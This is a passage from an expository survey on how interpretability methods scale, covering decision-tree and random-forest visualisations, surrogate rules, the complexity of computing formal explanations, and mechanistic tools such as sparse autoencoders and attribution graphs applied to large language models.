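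This works well for someone who wants to follow a single decision. To compare distant branches, a user can select several nodes, and the browser opens all their branches. The user still has to know where to look, since the symbol for a hidden branch shows its size but not its rules. Someone checking the lender's tree for a strange rule could easily leave that rule hidden. The browser's search helps only if the user can guess what to search for.

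Zooming with an overview hides detail but keeps the whole tree visible. The main view enlarges one part, and a small picture of the whole tree shows where that part lies. The user can't read two distant branches in detail at the same time, and moving between them takes time.

### Replacing the node-link diagram

An icicle plot draws each node as a rectangle directly below its parent, with a width proportional to the number of cases that reach it. If the breast tumour tree filled a 1,920-pixel screen, the leaf with 200 cases would be 1,100 pixels wide and the leaf with six cases would be 33. Readers can see where most cases go, but rare branches become too narrow to label. Van den Elzen and van Wijk decided against using icicle plots in BaobabView because deep nodes would have had no room for their charts.

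A treemap nests each node's rectangle inside its parent's and uses area to show size. It uses screen space efficiently, but Kovalerchuk and colleagues note that it hides the split thresholds. Without the thresholds, a reader can't follow a new case through the tree.

Woodburn, Yang and Marriott (2019), in *Interactive Visualisation of Hierarchical Quantitative Data*, compared these layouts on a hierarchy of categories with 7,548 nodes and 15 levels. They also tested a sundown chart, which is a semicircular version of the icicle plot. The hierarchy had 6,278 leaves and the monitor was only 2,560 pixels wide, so every layout came with zooming and an overview. The twelve participants took these average times:

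| Task | Icicle plot | Sundown chart | Treemap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a given path to a leaf | 32.6 s | 35.2 s | 53.0 s |
| Say how two nodes are related | 20.0 s | 20.6 s | 44.2 s |
| Find the closest ancestor that two nodes share | 20.3 s | 25.8 s | 33.0 s |

Participants also identified relationships less accurately with the treemap (91.4%) than with either of the other layouts (97.2%). They compared the sizes of two nodes about equally well with all three layouts.

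The experiment did not include node-link diagrams, which Barlow and Neville had compared with icicle plots, treemaps and circular layouts in 2001, using trees with fewer than 200 nodes. According to Woodburn and colleagues, participants in that study preferred the icicle plot and the node-link diagram, and were slower and less accurate with the treemap. The two studies give good reason to avoid treemaps when people need to understand a tree's structure, but they don't show whether icicle plots are better than node-link diagrams for large decision trees, where people also have to read thresholds.

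Another option is to keep the links but make each one's width proportional to the number of cases that pass through it. BaobabView divides each link into coloured bands, one for each class, and removes the charts from the nodes to make room. In their second example, van den Elzen and van Wijk used this display on a 154-node tree that predicts where a patient's cancer started. The tree has 88 leaves, so an ordinary diagram would have had about 22 pixels per leaf.

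The bands for lung, breast, and head and neck tumours were thick and rarely split, which meant the tree separated these classes easily. The bands for stomach and rectal tumours stayed entangled. Using a table of errors, the researchers noticed that the tree often classified stomach tumours as ovarian, so they recommended extra care when the tree's answer is "ovary".

This display shows how a fairly large tree handles whole classes of patients, but it no longer shows how feature values are distributed at each split. Bands with few cases are also nearly invisible. The designers read the 154-node tree themselves, so we can't conclude that other people could read a tree that size. Three decision-tree experts reacted positively to the tool, but van den Elzen and van Wijk left a formal user study for later.

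A rule table gives each path its own row and each feature its own column. Readers can compare conditions on the same feature by looking down a column, even if the paths were far apart in the tree. But they lose the hierarchy, which shows the conditions that paths share. The table can also get long. At 20 pixels per row, 512 paths would fill more than nine screens 1,080 pixels high.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether tables are easier to read than trees. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) had participants classify cases, check statements against a model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. Tables gave the best results, but Piltaver and colleagues point out that all the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning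 Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) cites one experiment in which trees were better than tables for interpreting conditional logic, and another in which structured text was better than both for finding the conditions that lead to a particular action. The best format seems to depend on the question and on the reader's experience.

*Task-based Visual Interactive Modeling* (Streeb, Metz and colleagues, 2021) surveyed decision-tree displays, compared how they support 16 tasks, and found that few supported the tasks involved in using a finished tree. Tools for developing classifiers offered a variety of designs, but almost all other displays were node-link diagrams. A loan officer or a doctor who uses a tree will therefore probably get a node-link diagram, which runs out of space after five or six levels.

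### Forests of hundreds of trees

A random forest can be hard to read even if each of its trees is small. A forest of 500 complete four-level trees has 15,500 nodes and 8,000 paths. Each applicant follows one path in every tree, so a full explanation of one decision includes 500 × 4 = 2,000 conditions.

Many of these conditions overlap, and software can merge them. For example, "income above 20,000", "income above 24,000" and "income below 31,000" become "income between 24,000 and 31,000". With 30 features, the 2,000 conditions reduce to at most 30 ranges. Anyone within all these ranges gets the same 500 votes and therefore the same decision. The ranges are a sufficient reason for the decision, but they may be so narrow that they fit almost nobody else, and many of them may be unnecessary.

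Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2022), in *VisRuler*, use ranges of this kind to display ensembles. Their tool, VisRuler, describes each path by a minimum and a maximum for every feature. It then places the paths on a two-dimensional map, with similar paths close together, so that a user can look for patterns and pick out individual rules. Their review of other tools describes several ways to make a forest easier to study:

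- **iForest** summarises the paths that the trees use for a particular case. It handles only two classes, and its flow diagram becomes crowded as the number of paths grows.
- **ExMatrix** arranges the forest's rules in a matrix. This copes well with many rules but does not help users find similar rules in different kinds of model.
- **RfX** maps the trees by how much they differ and lets engineers open one as a node-link diagram.
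- **Colorful trees** draws each tree as a plant whose appearance reflects the tree's properties. It helps developers adjust a forest's settings but can't explain an individual decision.

These criticisms come from the designers of VisRuler, a competing tool that has its own drawbacks. Its map shows users which paths are similar, but not the rule each path represents or how the paths' votes combine. All these displays summarise the forest or select parts of it. They can help someone investigate it, but nobody could use them to work out the forest's prediction for every applicant by hand, so the forest is still not a readable model.

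### Surrogates that grow too large

Instead of drawing the forest, an analyst can train a more readable surrogate to imitate it, but the surrogate may also grow too large to read. Di Castro and Bertini's 325-node surrogate tree has 163 leaves if all its splits have two branches, so each leaf gets about 12 pixels of width on a 1,920-pixel-wide screen. Surrogate trees for image classifiers can be far larger. *DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) cites one with hundreds of levels.

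Yuan and colleagues tried to avoid this growth with a method called Hierarchical Surrogate Rules:

1. Train a random forest, with 100 trees by default, to imitate the opaque model.
2. Search every tree for short paths that agree with the model often enough and apply to enough cases.
3. Pick the rule that covers the most cases, then the rule that covers the most remaining cases, and so on. Stop when no rule would add at least 0.5% of the cases that the whole pool of rules can cover.
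4. Join rules that begin with the same conditions into one tree-shaped display.

To keep the conditions simple, the method also replaces exact numbers with a few ranges, such as low, medium and high.

They compared the rules with single surrogate trees on ten datasets. Every rule had to agree with the model on at least 85% of the cases it covered. On most of the two-class datasets, rules with at most two conditions covered all the cases. Surrogate trees needed longer paths to reach similar coverage, because every path in a tree has to start with the same question. The rule sets usually contained more rules than the trees had paths, but about 15 rules were enough on nine of the ten datasets.

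Full coverage means that at least one rule applies to every case, but each rule could still disagree with the model on up to 15% of the cases it covered. When the researchers raised the required fidelity towards 90%, coverage fell sharply on every dataset, because too few rules qualified. A user who wants short rules therefore has to accept either more disagreement with the model or more cases that no rule covers.

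The resulting display puts each feature in its own column and each level of the tree in its own row. After a short introduction, 24 volunteers with some experience of machine learning used it to answer 233 of 240 questions correctly. They did not use an ordinary tree for comparison, so we can't tell how much the new layout helped.

Yuan and colleagues also watched seven data specialists at a bank use the tool to analyse a loan model. The specialists almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once, even when the rules on the screen were longer. Adding a third or fourth condition may therefore raise a rule's fidelity without helping the reader much, though seven people are too few to establish a general limit.

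DeforestVis takes this idea further by using decision stumps, which are trees with only one split. An algorithm called AdaBoost adds the stumps one at a time and gives more weight to cases that the earlier stumps got wrong. Each stump then gets a vote of

α = log((1 − error) / error),

where "error" is the weighted share of cases that it gets wrong. A stump with an error of 10% has a vote of 2.2, while one with an error of 40% has a vote of only 0.4. The surrogate's answer is the class with the larger total vote.

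| Data | Surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 3 stumps | over 97% |
| Breast tumours | 11 stumps | 100% |
| Diabetes | 8 stumps | over 90% |
| Diabetes | the most faithful of 50 surrogates, with many more stumps | about 96% |

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on other models. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues measured fidelity on the training data, and they imitated an explainable boosting machine, which they chose because it led to fewer rules than a random forest or XGBoost. An explainable boosting machine is mostly additive, and a set of stumps suits it particularly well because it is additive too.

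Stumps have more trouble with interactions. Like any additive model, they can't reproduce the loan tree exactly. For yes/no features, any set of stumps amounts to a points system. Suppose an applicant gets two points for low debt, one for high income and one for a guarantor, and needs three for approval. This system agrees with the loan tree on seven of the eight possible applicants. It wrongly declines the applicant with low income, high debt and a guarantor, who gets only one point. No other choice of points does better, so adding more stumps wouldn't help. A surrogate tree with seven nodes could match all eight decisions.

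## How the cost of computing an explanation grows

A program can search a forest's splits and report a short reason for one decision, even when nobody could draw the forest or read a surrogate for it. The time this takes depends on the kind of model and the question. For some combinations, it can grow so fast that no computer would finish.

### Polynomial, NP-hard and counting problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. With n² steps, doubling the input quadruples the number of steps. By contrast, trying every combination of n yes/no features takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra feature doubles the number.

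NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is difficult. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists. coNP is the class of yes/no problems for which a program can check a counterexample in polynomial time, and coNP-hard problems are as difficult as NP-hard ones.

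Σ₂ᵖ-hard and #P-hard problems are probably harder still. A program that got instant answers to NP problems would probably still need exponentially many such answers to solve a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem. A #P-hard problem involves counting solutions, not just determining whether one exists.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to compare kinds of model. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extended the comparison to ensembles and Shapley values. Between them they studied five questions about a model with yes/no features and a yes/no output:

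- **Checking a reason:** does this set of feature values fix the output whatever the other features are?
- **Smallest reason:** is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?
- **Smallest change:** can someone reverse the output by changing at most k features?
- **Counting:** if only some features are known, how many of the possible inputs does the model approve?
- **Shapley values:** what is the Shapley value of a given feature, if the features are independent?

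| Question | One tree | One linear model | Ensemble of trees or linear models | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |
| Smallest reason | NP-hard | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Counting | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Shapley values | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

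The loan tree shows why some of these questions are easy for a single tree. To check whether low debt and a guarantor are a sufficient reason for approval, a program starts at the root and follows both branches wherever the tree tests another feature. Here it follows both income branches and reaches only "approve" leaves, so the reason is sufficient. The check is easy because the program visits each node at most once.

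To find the smallest change that reverses an approval, the program works up from the leaves, giving each node the number of changes needed to reach a "decline" leaf from there. A "decline" leaf gets 0 and an "approve" leaf gets infinity. Each test gets either the number for the branch the applicant follows or 1 plus the number for the other branch, whichever is smaller. For the applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor, the debt test and the guarantor test each get 1. The root gets the smaller of 1 and 1 + 1, so one change, raising the debt, is enough.

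For a linear model, the program only needs to sort the features by how much they contribute to the score. The points system that came close to matching the loan tree gives two points for low debt and one each for high income and a guarantor, and it requires three for approval. The same applicant has four points. Low debt contributes the most, and losing it alone would reverse the decision. Low debt and high income together guarantee three points, so they are a smallest sufficient reason.

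The #P-hard entries for linear models come from the cut-off. Without a cut-off, and with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. With a cut-off, the program has to count how many combinations of the unknown features would reach it. Counting is still quick if the weights are small whole numbers, because the program can keep a table of how many combinations give each total.

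TreeSHAP can be fast on forests, even though the table lists Shapley values for ensembles as #P-hard, because it explains the share of votes before the cut-off turns that share into a final decision.

### Why the smallest reason is hard to find in one tree

For a single tree, it is easy to find a minimal sufficient reason, meaning one that is no longer sufficient if any feature is dropped. A program can start with all the applicant's features, try dropping each one, and put it back if the remaining set is no longer sufficient. The result depends on the order in which the program tries them. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have a large deposit and either a steady job or a guarantor, and it refuses someone who has none of these. The small deposit is a sufficient reason by itself, and so is the lack of both a steady job and a guarantor. A program that drops the deposit first will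 end with the two-feature reason, which is minimal but not the smallest.

Finding the smallest reason means choosing the fewest features that block the path to every leaf with the opposite answer. Barceló and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard using the dominating set problem, which is to find the fewest points in a network such that every other point is linked to a chosen one. They showed how to turn a network into a decision tree and an input, so that a small enough reason exists exactly when a small enough set of points does. A polynomial-time algorithm for trees would therefore also solve the dominating set problem in polynomial time, and with it every problem in NP.

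This matters little for a decision tree that people can read. If the reason may use only the features on a path with nine tests, a program can try all 512 subsets of those features.

### Why two linear models are already hard

A single linear model is easy to check, but Bassan and colleagues proved that two linear models voting together can be hard to check. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, if the list is 3, 5, 8 and 11 and the target is 16, then 5 and 11 work.

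An ensemble of two linear models can encode this subset-sum problem, with each number as the weight of a yes/no feature. One model votes yes if the total is at least 16, and the other votes yes if it is at most 16. The ensemble approves an applicant only if both vote yes, so the total must be exactly 16. After the ensemble refuses one applicant, checking whether it would refuse everyone is the same as checking whether the subset-sum problem has no solution. With five linear models, finding the smallest reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

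Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers can be large. A program could efficiently handle two hospital checklists with a few points per item by again keeping a table of the possible totals. The hardness result therefore applies only to the worst cases among linear models whose weights have many digits.

### Few large trees or many small ones

An ensemble with only a few trees is easier to explain. Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, so k trees with m leaves each allow at most mᵏ combinations of leaves. A program can check each combination, discard those with contradictory conditions, and add up the votes for the rest. Three trees with 64 leaves each have at most 262,144 combinations, which a computer can handle quickly. For any fixed number of trees, the work is polynomial in the size of the trees, except for finding the smallest reason, which is NP-hard even for one tree.

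With 100 trees of 64 leaves each, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose one leaf from each tree. Making the trees smaller does not remove the difficulty, because many tiny trees can together encode a hard logic problem. Suppose a lender has 1,000 rules, each of which approves applicants with a particular combination of three yes/no features. A seven-node tree can test one rule and vote yes if the applicant meets it. A forest with one such tree per rule, plus 999 trees that always vote yes, has 1,999 trees and needs 1,000 votes to approve, so it approves any applicant who meets at least one rule. Determining whether the forest approves everyone means determining whether the rules cover every possible applicant, which is coNP-hard in general.

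Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who care about explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. The number of trees does have to be small, because even ten trees with 64 leaves each have more than 10¹⁸ combinations of leaves. Deep trees are also harder for people to read, so the advice helps software that computes explanations more than it helps a loan officer who reads the trees directly.

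### Neural networks

All five questions are hard for a single neural network, because a network can imitate any logical formula. For instance, a unit that adds n inputs that are each 0 or 1, subtracts n − 1 and replaces negative results with 0 outputs 1 only when every input is 1. Combining networks into an ensemble doesn't move any of the questions into a harder complexity class, since a program can quickly merge the networks into one larger network.

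Explanations can also be harder to compute for deeper networks. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under a common assumption about complexity classes and with a limit on the precision of the weights.

Additive networks, which pass each feature through its own small network and add the results, are easier to explain. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents a way to find a smallest reason for such a network using a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output cannot change while some of its inputs vary. The number of verifier runs grows only logarithmically, and each run deals with one small network. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that this advantage disappears if the model may include terms that combine even a small, fixed number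 of features. The interactions that made opaque models more accurate than additive ones therefore also make exact explanations require much more computation.

### Conditions that a tree path does not need

In the eleven-node loan tree, the example applicant's path had one unnecessary condition, but a path can be much longer than a minimal reason. Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns at least one of ten kinds of collateral. Any tree for this rule that avoids needless tests must test for the ten kinds one after another. An applicant who owns only the last kind tested follows a path with ten conditions, although owning that kind is enough for approval. Izza and colleagues proved that even the smallest possible tree for this kind of rule has such paths.

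They also looked for unnecessary conditions in trees trained on public datasets. One of their two training programs, IAI, is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited it to six levels. On average, 32.1% of the paths in its trees contained at least one unnecessary feature, compared with 46.9% for the other program, ITI, which grew deeper trees. The affected paths in the IAI trees covered 20.1% of all possible inputs on average, but up to 89% for some datasets.

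Training methods that search for the best small tree still produce paths with unnecessary features. In published examples of such trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths had them. One path tested five features when two were enough.

The longest paths shrank the most. In a tree for thyroid disease, one path had 40 tests, but five or six features were enough to determine the prediction. Some of the 40 tests probably repeated the same feature with different thresholds, so a reader could have merged those tests without a special algorithm.

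Removing the unnecessary features takes little time. For the IAI trees, it took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds for training. Software that explains a decision by its path should therefore usually remove them.

### What exact solvers manage in practice

A worst-case result shows only that some forests are hard to explain. To test how hard real forests are, researchers use SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, translated a forest's paths and its majority vote into such conditions. The solver then searches for an input that matches the applicant on certain features but gets a different decision. If it proves that none exists, those features are a sufficient reason for the decision.

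*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that a program can find a minimal reason by dropping features one at a time, using about one solver check per feature. Finding the smallest reason takes a further optimisation step. Each check could take exponential time, but solvers can often rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

This usually works for forests. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) reports an average of 7.11 seconds per explanation for forests of 100 trees with depths from 3 to 10. The method also widens each feature's value to a range where possible, which takes extra computation.

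Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, compared their own method, which uses answer set programming (ASP), with PyXAI, an existing tool that uses a SAT solver. They ran both on 20 datasets, with 100 test cases from each. The ensembles had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 6, and each attempt was limited to 100 seconds.

| Task | PyXAI finished | ASP finished |
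|---|---|---|
| One minimal reason, random forest | 100% | 57.7% |
| One minimal change, random forest | 60.8% | 100% |
| All minimal changes, random forest | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| One tree-specific reason, boosted trees | 100% | 20.8% |

Two solvers can therefore perform very differently on the same forest, and neither was better at everything. Both were also much less likely to finish when asked for all the minimal changes instead of one.

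Explanations are harder to compute for neural networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports how long its software took to explain image classifiers of different sizes. It measures size by the number of units that apply a non-linear function, since these mainly determine how hard a network is to verify.

| Non-linear units | Average time per image |
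|---|---|
| 20 | 21 to 26 seconds |
| 100 | 14 to 48 seconds |
| 24,600 | 45 minutes to 2.5 hours |
| 230,000 | 4 to 7 hours |

The ranges cover different sets of images. The largest network has 17 million parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

These explanations also guarantee less than a sufficient reason does. For handwritten digits and the larger networks, the verifier allowed the other pixels to change by at most a quarter of the range from black to white, so a larger change might still alter the label. It also stopped any check after 60 seconds and kept the undecided pixel in the explanation. On the largest network, the average explanation contained 452 of a digit's 784 pixels, and the verifier had not shown that any of those 452 was necessary.

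De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the procedure so that undecided pixels could also vary in later checks. The time per digit fell from about 4 hours to 74 minutes. On average, the verifier found label-changing images for 207 pixels and left another 249 undecided. These averages come from only three images, but they show that exact methods are far from practical for large networks.

### What approximation gives up

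Accepting a reason that may be longer than necessary can save time, as with tree-specific reasons for boosted trees. Boosted trees add up scores, so the program adds up each tree's least favourable score among the leaves that can still be reached. If the total still supports the decision, the reason is sufficient. The program can examine each tree separately, which avoids the mᵏ combinations. However, one tree's worst leaf may require high income and another's low income. No applicant could reach both, so the program may keep features that it could safely drop.

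Another way is to accept a reason that usually holds. Anchors, a black-box method by Ribeiro and colleagues, looks for a short rule under which the prediction rarely changes when the other features are changed at random. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares it with PyXAI's exact reasons for random forests. On the six datasets for which both have results, Anchors averaged 2 to 3 conditions per explanation and the exact reasons averaged 5 to 38. The precision of the Anchors rules, meaning the share of cases meeting the conditions that belonged to the predicted class, was 98% to 100%.

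Surprisingly, Anchors was slower, taking between 4 and 26 seconds while the exact solver took less than 1.5. On these forests, Anchors gave shorter explanations but without the guarantee. Its rules also usually applied to more people. On the COMPAS data, they covered 12% of cases, compared with 2% for the exact reasons.

Approximation doesn't always make the theoretical problem easier. Finding a small set of features that fixes the output with at least a given probability can be harder than finding an exact reason, because checking a candidate involves counting. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that this difficulty extends to tree ensembles and neural networks. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, explanations based on changing the input are hard even to approximate.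 They warn policymakers as well as researchers about this, since a law could demand explanations that nobody can compute in reasonable time.

### When the explanation is too long to use

An explanation can be easy to compute but useless to the person who receives it. Suppose a points system has 100 yes/no features worth one point each and approves anyone with at least 50 points. For an applicant with all 100, a program can find a smallest sufficient reason almost instantly, but that reason contains 50 features. Barceló and colleagues accept this limit. They measure the work a computer has to do and do not claim that this determines what people find interpretable.

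The exact reasons for forests have the same problem. On the COMPAS data they averaged 33 conditions, down from 147 when the program merged the conditions on all the paths a case followed. But the data specialists in the study by Yuan and colleagues almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once.

A prediction can also have too many correct explanations to choose from. Takemura and colleagues counted majority reasons, which are minimal sets of conditions that guarantee the votes of more than half the trees. In the Titanic passenger data, the cases their solver finished had an average of 127,778 majority reasons each, with about 213 conditions per reason.

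## How white-box methods scale to large neural networks

Even a network 165,000 times smaller than Kimi K3 takes hours to explain with a verifier, and researchers who study the largest networks have mostly given up on guarantees. In work they call mechanistic interpretability, they look for the parts of a network that produce a particular output and try to describe in words what each part does.

### Why people can't read a network like a tree

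Each test in the loan tree makes sense by itself. A tiny neural network can be just as clear. Count high income, high debt and having a guarantor as 1, and their opposites as 0. Two units, A and B, are then enough to reproduce the tree:

A = max(0, income − debt)
B = max(0, guarantor − income)
output = A + B

A is 1 only for applicants with high income and low debt, and B is 1 only for those with low income and a guarantor. Each unit corresponds to one "approve" leaf.

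Another network gives the same eight answers:

C = max(0, income + guarantor − 1)
D = max(0, income + debt − 1)
output = income + guarantor − C − D

For the applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor, the output is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1. C is active when someone has both high income and a guarantor, and its weight of −1 only stops these two advantages from counting twice. A person who looked only at that weight might conclude that the lender penalises high earners for having a guarantor. A reader has to combine all four terms to find a rule. Ordinary training scores a network on its outputs, so these two networks would get the same score.

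Many researchers suspect that large networks represent more concepts than they have units, a phenomenon called superposition. Each concept would then be a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit would belong to many patterns, so knowing when one unit is active would reveal little about what the network is computing.

### Finding the circuit for one task

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, looked for the circuit that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, uses to answer multiple-choice questions. They couldn't study a smaller model because the 7-billion-parameter version chose the correct letter only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 68% for the full model.

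Chinchilla has 80 layers. Each contains 64 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations running side by side, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of ordinary units. That makes 5,200 parts. To test whether a part matters, the researchers used activation patching:

1. Run the model on a question whose answer is, say, B, and record the part's activation.
2. Run the model on a question with a different answer, but replace the part's activation with the recorded one.
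3. Measure how much the score for B rises.

The rise is the part's total effect, including whatever later parts do in response. Its direct effect is only its own contribution to the final score. Direct effects take little computation because the final scores are close to a sum of all the parts' contributions, and all of them can be measured in one run. Measuring total effects requires a separate run for each part. Testing every connection between parts would require checking more than 13 million pairs, and that number grows with the square of the number of parts.

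Lieberum and colleagues therefore computed the direct effect of every part and patched only the most important ones. Forty-five parts, fewer than 1% of the total, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects. Patching all 45 at once restored most of the model's accuracy.

Working out what those parts do was harder. Some heads, which the researchers called "correct letter" heads, find the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. The researchers suspected these heads identify "the Nth item in a list". When they compressed the information each head uses to find the label down to three dimensions, the heads worked just as well on ordinary questions. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The heads apparently rely partly on position in the list and partly on the particular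 letters.

Patching can also mislead, because if later parts of the network compensate for a change, an important part may seem to have no effect. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the final step of one task, in which Chinchilla chooses the answer's letter, and not how it determines which answer is right. They describe finding and classifying circuits by hand as very labour-intensive and recommend automating it.

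### Sparse autoencoders

If a network spreads its concepts over many units, researchers can train a second network to separate them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item has a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the units, and a strength that depends on the input. If x is the list of activations, the strength of item i is

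fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

and the rewritten activations are

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the item's direction. Training chooses w, b, c and d to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The squared distance measures how much the items fail to reproduce. The sum penalizes the use of items, so that most strengths end up at 0, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could write the activations as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both are exact, but the penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so training favours the second, which uses only one direction. This dictionary has three directions for two units, and a larger one can likewise list more concepts than a layer has units.

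Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that the method works on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries on its middle layer. Many items were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Items in the dictionary | Dead | Items still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
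| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working items. On average, fewer than 300 items were active on a token, and these explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations in all three dictionaries.

Some items have clear meanings. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the training data contained only text. Another responds to insecure code. When the researchers set this item to five times its highest observed strength, Sonnet wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw, instead of the safe program it normally wrote. This is good evidence that the item affects Sonnet's behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

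The computation needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of items in it multiplied by the number of training steps, and the best number of steps also rises as more computation is available. Rare concepts need larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues think they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every concept in Sonnet. Finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Sonnet did, which they call untenable without more efficient methods.

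They also had no direct way to measure success. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few items, but researchers want a correct explanation, and a dictionary can score better on the objective without explaining the network more correctly. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a standard analysis of brain scans that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. The experiment with insecure code is more convincing than a plausible label because it changed what Sonnet wrote.

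### A new dictionary for every model and layer

A direction learned from one layer has no fixed meaning in another model, so researchers must train new dictionaries for each new model they study, and they usually want dictionaries for several layers. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The dictionaries cover four places in each of the model's 32 layers, with two sizes for each place.

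For this model, each item has two lists of 4,096 numbers, one for detecting it and one for its direction. A dictionary of the larger size, with about 131,000 items, therefore holds about 1.07 billion numbers. Together, the 128 dictionaries of that size hold about 137 billion, 17 times as many as the model they describe.

Gemma Scope 2 is a collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing such dictionaries, lists it among its featured releases. Google DeepMind said the collection has more than a trillion parameters in total and required storing about 110 petabytes of data. The five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, add up to only about 44 billion.

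However, a dictionary only has to be trained once. Templeton and colleagues could then usually find the items for a given concept with one or a few well-chosen prompts. Other researchers can reuse a public dictionary if they study the same model. A company that replaces its model every few months gets much less use out of each dictionary.

### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists the concepts that are active in a layer but doesn't show how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, connect them in an attribution graph, which traces the steps behind one output. Their method works as follows:

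1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the model's MLPs will output instead of rewriting activations that already exist. Each item reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record which items are active. Add an error term wherever the items fail to reproduce an MLP's output, so that the final answer matches the model's exactly.
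3. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation constant, as some versions of relevance propagation do. The items then affect one another linearly.
4. Draw an arrow from each item s to each later item t that it affects, with the value aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ is the weight of all the paths between them. The arrows into t add up to its total input.
5. Remove the items and arrows that have little influence on the output.
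6. Interpret what remains, then change some of the items in the original model to check that the output responds as the graph predicts.

One prompt introduced the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and gave the first letter of its acronym. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" leads to nodes that promote its initial, and these lead to a node that promotes "DAG".

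Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. To see how much the features miss, they replaced the research model's MLPs with the largest transcoder and left out the error terms. The most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of prompts, and on fewer with smaller transcoders. The test excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text.

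Deeper models need disproportionately larger transcoders, because each item needs a separate direction for every layer it writes to. An item has 9 directions on average in a model with 17 MLP layers, and would have about 40 in a model with 80. If the number of items per layer stays the same, doubling a model's depth roughly quadruples the number of directions.

The graphs are also large. About a hundred items are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the least important parts typically cuts the number of items by a factor of ten and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. The reduced graph often still has hundreds of items and tens of thousands of arrows.

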